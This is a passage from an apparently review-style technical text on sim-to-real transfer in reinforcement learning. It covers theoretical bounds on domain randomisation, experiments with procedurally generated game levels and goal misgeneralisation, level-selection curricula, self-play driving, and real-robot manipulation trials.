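| M candidates, separated by δ | at most DM³/δ⁴ |
| M candidates, not separated | at most D√(M³H) |
| Infinitely many candidates | at most D√(dH)/ν + Lε |
| Hardest family of M candidates, any policy | at least √(DMH) |

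Fickinger and colleagues later tightened the bound for separated families, but only in the logarithmic factors. The M³ and δ⁴ remain.

A set of M slot machines illustrates the lower bound in the last row. All but one pay out half the time, and the other pays out more often by a small margin m. Finding it takes about 1/m² tries per machine, or M/m² altogether. If m is about √(M/H), then H tries are not enough, and a player loses about mH, which is √(MH). Chen and colleagues add travel between the machines, which brings in D. This limit holds for every policy with memory, so a better training method would not remove it. It grows with H at the same rate as the upper bound for unseparated families, but the two differ by a factor of M√D, so nobody yet knows how fast the loss must grow with the number of candidates.

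The gap for unseparated families grows as √H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues emphasise this result, which is impressive for a policy that has never seen the real environment. However, the bound is informative only when it is below H, the most that any policy can lose, and this requires very long episodes. The next table shows how long they must be, with the constants set to 1, the logarithms ignored, D = 20, δ = 0.5 and 50 steps per second.

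| Candidates | Separated | Not separated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 74 days | 93 days |
| 1,000 | about 200 years | about 250 years |

Including the logarithms would make these times longer. A policy may well do much better than its bound. But for a walking robot whose episodes last a minute, the bounds do not rule out total failure, even with ten candidates.

### Infinitely many candidates

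Friction, mass and delay vary continuously, so a realistic family is infinite and M × C gives no limit at all. Chen and colleagues replace the count of candidates with a probability. Let ν be the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of the real environment, for some suitable measure of distance between environments. The bound on the gap becomes

C/ν + Lε,

where L limits how quickly the trained policy's reward can change with distance. The argument is the same as before. The average gap over all draws is at most C, so the draws near reality contribute at most C to it. Those draws have total probability ν, so their own average gap is at most C/ν. The term Lε covers the remaining difference between these neighbours and the real environment.

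The published condition limits changes in the trained policy's reward, but the argument is valid only if the best achievable reward is also similar throughout the neighbourhood. Otherwise, a large reward could be available in the real environment but in none of its neighbours, and a policy could miss it with almost no effect on its average. The argument holds if the best achievable reward also changes by at most Lε, but the last term then doubles.

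For infinite families, C grows as D√(dH), where d measures how many different observations it can take to tell the candidates apart. Dividing by ν weakens the bound much more. Suppose the simulator varies ten independent parameters, and a draw is close to reality only if each parameter falls in the right tenth of its range. Then ν is 10⁻¹⁰. In an episode of 1,000 steps, even a reference policy that loses only one step's reward gives a bound of 10 billion, although the largest possible loss is 1,000. If we take D and d as 1 and again ignore logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only when the episode has more than 10²⁰ steps, which would take over 60 billion years at 50 steps per second.

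Widening the neighbourhood does not make the bound small enough to be useful. If each parameter only has to fall in the right half of its range, ν rises to 1/1,024. With C = 1, the bound is then 1,024 + Lε, which is still above 1,000. Lε also grows, because the neighbourhood now contains environments quite unlike the real one. A better reply is that many of the ten parameters may hardly affect the reward, so a draw need not match them. If only three matter, ν is 1/1,000 and the first term falls to 1,000. The bound still excludes nothing, but it depends strongly on the number of parameters that matter.

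An example from the appendix by Chen and colleagues shows how a policy can fail in an environment that was included in its training. One lever gives a reward of 0.5 in every environment. A second gives less than 0.25 in all environments except one, where it gives 1. Suppose there are 4,005 environments and each episode has 1,000 steps. Trying the second lever once loses more than 0.25 in each of 4,004 environments, or more than 1,001 in total, while switching to it in the remaining environment gains at most 500. The policy with the best average reward therefore never pulls the second lever, and if the exceptional environment is the real one, it loses half of the achievable reward. Memory doesn't help, because the policy never makes the observation that would reveal which environment it is in.

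### Accidents that cannot be undone

Chen and colleagues assume that a policy can get from any state to any other in D steps on average, and they prove that their results need this assumption. They call it natural and give the example of a robot arm, which can move between positions in roughly constant time.

Their counterexample amounts to a robot facing M doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. In each candidate environment, a different room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the others give nothing. The robot cannot tell beforehand which door is right. With ten doors and 1,000 steps, a policy that knew the environment would earn almost 1,000. The best policy without that knowledge averages about 100, a loss of about 900. Doubling the episode length roughly doubles the loss, so the loss per step never shrinks.

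A broken leg also violates the assumption, as does a fall if the robot cannot get up again. A robot that can stand up by itself may satisfy it, but D must then account for the time this takes. The theorems therefore assume that a mistake only causes a delay. They exclude permanent damage, which is usually what people who ask for a safety guarantee care about most.

### Whether training finds the best policy

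Lemma 1 assumes a perfect learner, which Chen and colleagues describe as an ideal scenario, but we can extend it to an imperfect one. If the trained policy's average reward is lower than the best possible average by an amount s, step 2 of the proof gives an average gap of at most C + s, and the final bound becomes M(C + s). With 100 candidates and 1,000 steps, a shortfall of 10, or 1 per cent of the maximum reward, adds 1,000 to the bound, which is as much as the maximum reward itself. A policy that falls 1 per cent short on average in training can therefore have no guarantee in the real environment.

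Theory also gives reasons to expect a shortfall. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study collections of environments that have very similar dynamics and rewards and share an optimal policy. They prove that in the worst case, no algorithm can use a manageable number of simulator queries to find a policy that generalises, even if each environment is easy to solve separately. A stronger similarity condition makes the problem manageable.

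Another difficulty arises if engineers train on a small sample of environments instead of the whole family. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the agent is then uncertain about which environment it is in, even if its sensors show the complete current state. Several environments are consistent with everything in its training, and they may require different actions.

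One illustration is a guessing game in which the agent sees an image and guesses its category, receiving a penalty for each wrong guess before trying again. A policy that has memorised the training images gets them all right the first time, so it never learns what to do after a mistake. If it is right on 70 per cent of new images, it may repeat the same wrong answer on the other 30 per cent until time runs out. A policy that rules out each failed answer would need at most as many guesses as there are categories. Both policies get perfect scores in training, so the training reward does not favour the better one. With a larger and more varied training set, memorising becomes harder and ruling out failed answers starts to improve the training reward.

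### What recordings add

Recordings of the real system could remove the tiny probabilities that make the result for the infinite case weak. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a training distribution fitted to recordings eventually puts more than half of its weight within any chosen distance of the true parameters. Lemma 1 does not require environments to be drawn uniformly, so it also applies to the fitted distribution. In the example with ten parameters, 1/ν then falls from 10 billion to less than 2.

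However, the result concerns a limit, so it shows that some finite number of recorded transitions is enough without specifying the number. It also depends on conditions, several of which Fickinger and colleagues can relax.

| Condition | How it can fail | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Some parameter setting reproduces reality exactly | Carpet gives underfoot, but every simulated floor is rigid | The fit approaches the best available explanation of the recordings |
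| The recordings identify the parameters | The robot only ever walked slowly in a straight line | The fit approaches a set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well |
| Recorded transitions are independent | Each step of a walk depends on the one before | A weaker form of convergence, if the statistics of the recording do not drift |
| No recorded transition is nearly impossible under any distribution considered | Bell-shaped noise makes large deviations extremely improbable | A weaker form of convergence, if such transitions are rare enough |

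Fickinger and colleagues show that, when recordings are incomplete, a small change in the data will not make the fit jump to a distant solution. They cannot say how large the set of equally good solutions is, or how much the robot's behaviour would differ between them in situations outside the recordings.

They also consider the case where no simulator in the family matches reality. Let Δ be the largest difference between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's gap in the real environment is at most its gap in the fitted one plus 4H²Δ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. H is squared because an early error changes which states the robot visits later, so errors accumulate over the episode. For 1,000 steps, this limit is below 1,000 only if Δ is less than 1 in 4,000.

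That requirement is very strict, because the difference has to be small even in states that the recordings never reached. If the simulator has no randomness and places a foot a tenth of a millimetre from its real position, it gives the real outcome a probability of zero, and Δ takes its maximum value of 1. The theorem also describes training on averaged dynamics, as if the simulator redrew its parameters at every step, whereas engineers usually draw them once per episode. The two are nearly the same only if the fitted distribution is already very narrow.

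### Linear systems

Fujinami and colleagues proved a bound on the sim-to-real gap for continuous actions in 2025, for the linear quadratic regulator. However, Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, write that all the bounds known to them require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. Those bounds would therefore not cover their own controller, which balances a pendulum on a moving cart and can apply any voltage between −10 and 10.

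Fujinami and colleagues compare domain randomisation with robust control and with *certainty equivalence*, which designs the controller as if the estimated parameters were exactly right. All three methods estimate the parameters from N experiments. Once N is large enough, the bound on the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N for each method. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, this rate matches the best that any method could achieve, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control is larger, and they suspect, but have not proved, that this difference is unavoidable.

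For domain randomisation, the result uses a training distribution that narrows as data accumulate. Widening the distribution only raises the bound, so the bound would be lowest with no randomisation. Fujinami and colleagues choose the widest distribution that preserves the 1/N rate. The theorem therefore shows that randomisation does not worsen this rate when data are plentiful, but it does not show that randomisation helps.

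One of their examples suggests that randomisation should help when data are scarce. Without control, a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, and the controller subtracts a fixed amount from this factor. If the engineers estimate the uncontrolled factor as 1.01, certainty equivalence subtracts only 0.0424, because the example penalises control effort heavily. The true factor then becomes 1.0076, so disturbances double about every 92 steps.

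Suppose the engineers randomise the factor between 0.96 and 1.06. A controller that leaves part of this range unstable has an infinite average cost, so the optimiser must subtract at least 0.06 from the factor. That brings the true factor down to 0.99 or less, and disturbances die away.

A stable controller can still perform badly. If each step shrinks a disturbance only to 0.9999 of its size, random disturbances build up until the variance of the system's state is about 5,000 times that of the noise in a single step. Fujinami and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a controller trained on a wide distribution performs very badly on systems close to the real one, even if it does well elsewhere. They therefore have no proof that domain randomisation needs less data than certainty equivalence. In simulations of a pendulum and a linear system with three state variables, however, domain randomisation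 did better when data were scarce.

The proof also requires an extremely narrow training range, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide in the example with the factor of 1.05. Yet a direct calculation by Fujinami and colleagues shows that a single controller can stabilise every system with a factor between 0.3 and 1.8. The theorem is correct, but its conditions are much stricter than necessary and exclude nearly all the ranges an engineer would use.

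There has been more progress on the assumption that training finds the best controller. Fujinami and colleagues used gradient descent without a proof that it converges. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses a different algorithm, which keeps the controlled systems stable and lowers the average cost over a sample of systems at each iteration. In general, the paper proves only that the algorithm converges towards points where the cost has zero slope, which may not be optimal. Under a further condition called gradient dominance, every such point is optimal, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The paper leaves non-linear systems, which include legged robots, for future work.

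### What robustness requires of an agent

The results so far concern how well a policy will perform when trained by a given method. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume that an agent already has low regret under a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a model of what intervening on each variable would change. If the agent's decisions are always optimal, the model is exact.

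The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose our robot can walk fast, which earns 1, or 0 if it slips, or walk slowly, which always earns 0.8. Fast walking is better as long as the chance of slipping is below 0.2. We tell the robot that someone has wetted some share of the floors and dried the rest, and that dry floors are never slippery. If it switches to slow walking once 40 per cent of the floors are wet, it must be treating the chance of slipping on a wet floor as 0.5, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With enough such changes, an observer can reconstruct how the relevant variables affect each other.

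The theorem covers an agent that knows which change has taken place and makes a single decision that does not alter the environment. A walking robot makes a long series of decisions and usually has to infer what has changed, so the result does not apply to it directly. It does suggest a limit on how well an agent can do by relying on accidental patterns in training. If wet floors are always shiny in the simulator, a policy can do well by slowing down on shiny floors, but it will also slow down on dry polished stone. Randomising shine and friction separately removes that correlation. Engineers can only do this for variables that the simulator contains, and the theorem does not guarantee that training on them will produce a robust agent.

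### From the theorems to a particular robot

Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without real-world training data. These conditions are fairly ordinary in learning theory, but they are strong assumptions about a robot. To apply the bound to a trained network, an engineer would need values for D, L and ν, which all depend on the real environment. Simulation alone cannot measure how far the simulator is from reality. The engineer would also have to show that the network's average reward is close to the best possible average, which nobody knows for a task like walking.

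Even a proof that the gap is small would not show what kind of failure to expect, because the gap is an average over episodes. An average loss of 10 out of 1,000 could come from a robot that is always slightly slow or from one that falls at the start of one episode in a hundred.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the real environment belongs to the family of simulated ones. Fujinami and colleagues point out that a key reason domain randomisation succeeds in robotics is that it tolerates errors the system model cannot represent, but they leave this effect for future theory. The bound by Fickinger and colleagues for a simulator that does not match reality includes a penalty for every such error and does not account for randomisation making the policy less sensitive to it. Present theorems therefore do not explain why a policy trained only on rigid simulated floors might walk well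 on carpet.

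## Controlled experiments in generated games and simulated worlds

Theorems about transfer describe an ideal policy, and their bounds are usually too loose to predict how a trained network will perform. Researchers can measure that performance directly in computer games with generated levels. A level generator is a program that turns a number, called the seed, into a level, and the same seed always produces the same level. An experimenter can train one policy on 100 seeds and another on 10,000, keep everything else equal, and test both on seeds that weren't used to train either.

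Such tests take few resources, so researchers can run them on thousands of fresh levels. The test levels also come from the same distribution as the training levels, so a change in distribution cannot explain a policy's failure. Engineers never have that assurance with a real robot, which limits how far results from games apply to robots.

### How many levels a policy needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun when the most common benchmarks still tested policies on their training environments. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a single coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. The policy sees the screen as a 64 by 64 pixel image.

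Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more policy on an unlimited supply of levels, where almost every episode used a new one. Each policy trained for 256 million time steps, which covered about 2 million levels in the unlimited case. The researchers then ran 10,000 episodes on the training levels and 10,000 on new ones. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

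| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With only 100 training levels, each one came up roughly 20,000 times. Both networks solved nearly all the training levels but failed on a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 8,000 training levels to bring the generalisation gap below one percentage point. The simple network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000 levels, and its training score had dropped by ten points, presumably because it could not memorise so many levels.

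Other games needed different numbers of training levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. In randomly generated mazes, a network with memory trained on 8,000 mazes solved 98 per cent of those but only 83 per cent of new ones, and the gap did not fall below one percentage point until 64,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, where the character has to search for several coins, the gap had almost closed by 6,400 levels, with mean scores of 11.7 on training levels and 11.4 on new ones. However, policies trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new ones, so extra variety still improved performance beyond 6,400 levels.

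Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce memorisation while training on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles, which they compare to domain randomisation, raised the test score. So did standard methods from supervised learning, such as penalising large network weights. Making the policy act more randomly, or sometimes replacing its actions with random ones, helped more than any of these.

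A year later, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen's 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies memorised small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score rose again once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning it usually falls as the set grows. They attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum in large sets, in which skills learned on some levels help on others.

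"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" also tested an older style of training, in which every episode starts on the same level and continues through the same sequence until the character fails. Training scores rose steadily, and policies became competent at the first several levels in most games. But when the levels came in a random order, the scores showed that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

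If a policy solves 9,830 of 10,000 random new levels from a generator, ordinary sampling theory puts its true success rate between about 98.0 and 98.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This amounts to a probabilistic guarantee, but only for levels from that generator. Kirk and colleagues also object that purely generated benchmarks limit the precision of research. The seed used to generate a level doesn't describe what the level contains. If a policy solves level 11 and fails on level 12, researchers can't tell from the seeds whether the second level had more monsters or just a different background. They recommend generators that also let the experimenter control individual properties.

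### A coin in a different place

Experimenters can control the coin's position in CoinRun. The original generator always puts it at the right end of the level, so a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that runs right earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 100,000 of these levels, more than ten times as many as the deeper network had needed to close its gap. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The character still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

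Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The policy keeps its skills in the new environment but behaves as if it had been rewarded for something else during training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

The average score can hide the difference and look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares its title with the game, a policy with standard training collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50 per cent for how often a character gets the coin merely in passing. The small gap might reflect only the trained policy's skill at staying alive.

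To find out what their policy had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The value network predicted the most future reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its predictions. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though both had trained on the same reward.

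When the coin was in a random place in only 2 per cent of training levels, policies missed it far less often at test time, and larger shares helped more. If a policy ignores the coin but picks up about half of the misplaced ones by accident, it loses only about 1 per cent of its reward, as much as policy A loses by falling on one floor in 100. Heading for the coin still earns a slightly higher average reward, because the policy gives up nothing in the other 98 per cent of levels, whereas the alternative to A was a slower walk on every floor.

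The added variety does not always have to cover the whole range. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. This does not seem to be a general rule. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training improved results in fully random mazes, but the policy continued to rely on location until the area was quite large.

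The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in layout, obstacles and appearance, but the coin was always at the right end, so the policy did not learn to look for the coin. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. As with shine and friction on the simulated floors, variety helps only if the misleading feature varies independently of whatever earns the reward.

It is hard to list all such features beforehand. Langosco and colleagues trained another policy to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had not distinguished colour from shape, so an engineer who wanted the policy to reach the line would have had to think of including lines in other colours.

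A change in proportions can have a similar effect, even if every object is familiar. In one game, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the policy learned to prioritise collecting keys, which is sensible when they are scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

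### Selecting levels by regret

If a few unusual levels can make so much difference, waiting for random sampling to produce them seems wasteful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes selecting levels by regret. A policy that ignores the coin has the highest regret where the coin has moved, so a method that looks for high regret should keep returning to those levels. The usual technique, *prioritised level replay*, draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. As the paper points out, it can replay only levels that random sampling has already produced. If the generator never moves the coin, replay cannot provide levels where it has moved. ACCEL, a related method, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, but it can change only the properties that the experimenter has made editable.

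Like PAIRED, these methods can only estimate regret. One common estimate is the highest score so far on a level minus the value network's predictions. Another averages the amounts by which results exceed those predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined which levels these estimates select. They mainly tested a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles using laser range readings. The estimates followed the policy's success rate more than its regret, probably because the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings. As a result, the stores filled with levels that the policy had already mastered. Averaged over training, its success rate on stored levels was between 84 and 97 per cent, depending on the method.

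Rutherford and colleagues suggest a simpler score. If a policy succeeds on a level with probability p, they define the level's *learnability* as

p(1 − p).

Learnability is zero for levels the policy always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time. The levels stored by the regret methods averaged only 0.01 to 0.02. For the wheeled robot, the new method runs the policy on 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates and trains it on the 100 with the highest learnability, which averaged 0.22.

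On 10,000 new levels, all the methods, including random sampling, had similar average success rates, but selection by learnability was clearly better on the levels where each policy did worst. In a harder version with four robots, selection by learnability beat random sampling, but the regret methods did not.

A further comparison suggests that the problem is with the estimates of regret, not with the idea of selecting levels by regret. Rutherford and colleagues selected levels by the policy's failure rate, but only from levels they knew to be solvable, which is close to selecting by true regret. This worked about as well as selecting by learnability. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same rule performed poorly because it kept selecting impossible ones, much as a generator that minimises reward keeps selecting frictionless ice.

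Using the same episodes to choose a policy's worst levels and to measure its success on them can make the policy look worse than it is. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of a policy that succeeds half the time on each of 2,000 levels. If a researcher plays every level four times, the quarter with the lowest scores will have an apparent success rate of 19 per cent, through bad luck alone. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by choosing the worst levels from one set of episodes and measuring success in a second set.

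Their method applies only where an episode ends in clear success or failure and the environment behaves the same way each time. It also needs extra episodes, which are practical only in a fast simulator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the learnability score, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret but introduces a new estimate of it, which it reports improves every selection method tested.

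### Legged robots on held-out terrain

Most of these comparisons used mazes and other simple worlds, but Gilewicz and colleagues tested fourteen methods on five simulated four-legged robots. They ran each method five times on each robot, for 350 training runs in total. On each robot, every method used the same learning algorithm and number of training steps. Eight numbers define each piece of terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width.

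They tested the policies on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on seven types of structured terrain that no method had used in training, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the robot stayed upright and travelled far enough, for six of the methods and two of the robots.

| How the method chooses terrain | Go1, random | Go1, held-out types | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out types |
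|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| At random, all at a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

Uniform random sampling was neither the best method nor statistically tied with the best on any robot or test set. This is a poor result for the simplest form of domain randomisation, but it doesn't show that training should be guided by regret. Policies trained only on easy ground did about as well as the best methods on random terrain. Uniform sampling may have done badly mainly because much of the terrain was too hard for a robot that had not yet learned to walk, a problem Akkaya and colleagues suspected with wide fixed ranges.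 PAIRED, whose rival policy doubles the amount of simulation, did worse than uniform sampling on Go1's random terrain.

Training on easy ground prepared policies less well for the held-out terrain types. On Go1, the solve rate of these policies was 7 percentage points lower than that of policies trained with the stepwise method, although the two had tied on random terrain. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on the held-out types. On Barkour, replay by learnability was far behind on random terrain but had the highest score of all fourteen methods on the held-out types. An engineer who chose a method by its score on terrain from the training generator could therefore choose the wrong one for other terrain.

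The held-out terrain types mostly test new arrangements of familiar features, because slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks all occur in the random levels too. The tests on random terrain also favour the easy methods to some extent, since a quarter of full difficulty is closer to what they trained on than to what uniform sampling trained on. At full difficulty, no method exceeded 5 per cent on three of the robots. Small differences in the table mean little, because there were only five runs per method and no statistical correction for the many comparisons.

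### Worlds with many different tasks

A generator can vary the task as well as the terrain. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world with generated landscapes and multiplayer games. Policies trained there in successive generations, each learning partly by imitating the best policy of the previous generation. The resulting policies failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, and the paper describes those tasks as humanly impossible. The measure of general ability changed as the policies improved, so the scores are hard to compare with those from other studies.

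AdA, the successor to XLand's policies, gets several attempts at each task and can improve from one to the next. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both AdA and the humans improved with practice, at similar rates on most tasks. With more attempts, AdA's score rose on over 80 per cent of the task set.

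Hand-written tasks are a stronger test than further draws from a generator, because people can write tasks that the generator would rarely or never produce. In their CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues cite a finding by Justesen and others that success on human-designed game levels depends strongly on the generator that produced the training levels. But AdA's hand-written tasks still take place in the same simulated world as its training, and the comparison with humans uses median scores. The median is a reasonable summary of typical ability, but it would not change if the 14 lowest of the 30 scores all dropped to zero, so it is a poor measure of how often the policy fails badly.

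*Kinetix* (2024) applies an open-ended task space to physics-based control. This brings work on general game-playing policies closer to the problems robots face, although the physics is still simulated.

### Driving among copies of the same policy

In the largest experiment of this kind, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any recordings of human drivers. They used *self-play*, in which copies of the policy control the other road users, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors.

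*TerraZero* (2026) describes the method as self-play combined with domain randomisation, on entirely synthetic maps. According to *SHRED* (2026), the variety among road users comes mainly from extra inputs to the shared network, which make its copies behave differently. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians all use the same underlying equations of motion and get their destinations from the same procedure.

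*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports the best results to date on three independent driving benchmarks. Its policy also beat earlier ones on recorded real-world scenarios with human drivers. This is stronger evidence than a test on more of Gigaflow's own maps would be, because other people built the benchmarks and the recordings came from real traffic, but it is weaker evidence than a road test. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that earlier self-play research on driving gave policies a list of road and vehicle coordinates instead of camera images. That research therefore did not test whether a policy could recognise other road users from images, such as a cyclist in the rain.

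The study reports more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which cites the figure, notes that it comes from a long test in self-play, where the policy drives among copies of itself. This resembles testing the CoinRun policy with the coin still at the right end, because whatever the copies have in common stays the same as in training.

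Suppose all the copies had learned to let a car from the left go first at an unmarked crossing. They would never collide with each other over this rule, but in a country where drivers give way to the right, a human arriving from the policy's right would expect to go first, and the policy would not give way. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this kind of divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because policies that maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

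*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the approach in a different simulator, PufferDrive, with the aim of eventually using the policies in the Estonian city of Tartu. The extra inputs produced the intended variety of driving styles, but the policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. The training differed from Gigaflow's in several major ways, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the original figure.

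Some newer projects change what Gigaflow kept fixed. *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and ways of choosing destinations, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trains policies from simulated camera images.

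## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot exposes a policy to effects missing from the simulator because nobody thought of them or knew how to model them, such as a flexing frame or a worn tyre. To find out whether randomisation helps with these effects, researchers need to train several policies that differ only in what the simulator varied, then run them all on the same robot. A single policy that works on hardware is weaker evidence, because its success may be due more to a well-calibrated simulator, a good reward function or months of adjustment than to randomisation.

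### Ten thousand trials at a table

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, a study with more than 10,000 trials on a two-armed robot. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It learned each of five tasks by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations, with no data from the real robot.

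Earlier studies usually applied every kind of randomisation at once, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. Jin and colleagues trained policies while varying one property at a time: the textures of the walls and table, the lighting, irrelevant objects on the table, the table's height (by up to 3 cm either way) or the camera's position (by up to 1 cm). They also trained policies with no variation and with all five kinds at once. They tested each policy in 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup task. Some trials used a standard scene with a white background, the objects from training and no clutter. The others changed the background, lighting, clutter or objects. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

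| Varied in training | Press a bell | Put a cup on a coaster | Hammer a block | Stack two bowls | Pick up two bottles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Irrelevant objects | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
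| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Mean success was about five times as high with all five kinds of variation as with none. Varying table height and camera position by only a few centimetres helped more than any variation in appearance. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation strengthens the link between the policy's visual input and its movements.

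The counts for individual conditions fit this explanation. In the standard scene, which the researchers had not deliberately changed, policies trained without variation succeeded in 14 of 120 trials and policies trained with varied table height in 50. A real table and camera never sit exactly where the simulator puts them. If the bell is always at the same height in training, a policy can learn to reach down to that height without judging it from the image, and a small error in the set-up can then make it miss.

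Policies sometimes did better when training varied a different property from the one that changed at test time. On cluttered tables, policies trained with clutter succeeded in 32 of 360 trials, while policies trained on clean tables of varying height succeeded in 55. Presumably a policy that often misses the bell on an empty table gains little from learning to ignore other objects.

Jin and colleagues also tested the policies in simulation with unseen textures, objects, lighting and positions. For stacking bowls, the policy trained with all five kinds of variation scored 65 per cent in simulation and 63 per cent on the real robot. For hammering a block, it scored 49 per cent in simulation and 11.5 per cent on the real robot, where it failed all 60 trials with clutter. The simulated scores were therefore a poor guide to which task would transfer badly.

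The study also included policies trained with combinations of three properties, but its detailed counts for these are unreliable because those for the bell task are identical to those for the bottle task and contradict the study's summary.

Redrawing the background or camera position at every simulated time step worked better than drawing it once per episode. The mean real-world success rate rose from 15 to 21 per cent for the background and from 21 to 27 per cent for the camera, but redrawing the lighting at every step made almost no difference. Unlike resizing stacked cubes, changing the background during an episode doesn't disturb the simulated physics. Jin and colleagues kept the table height and clutter fixed within each episode.

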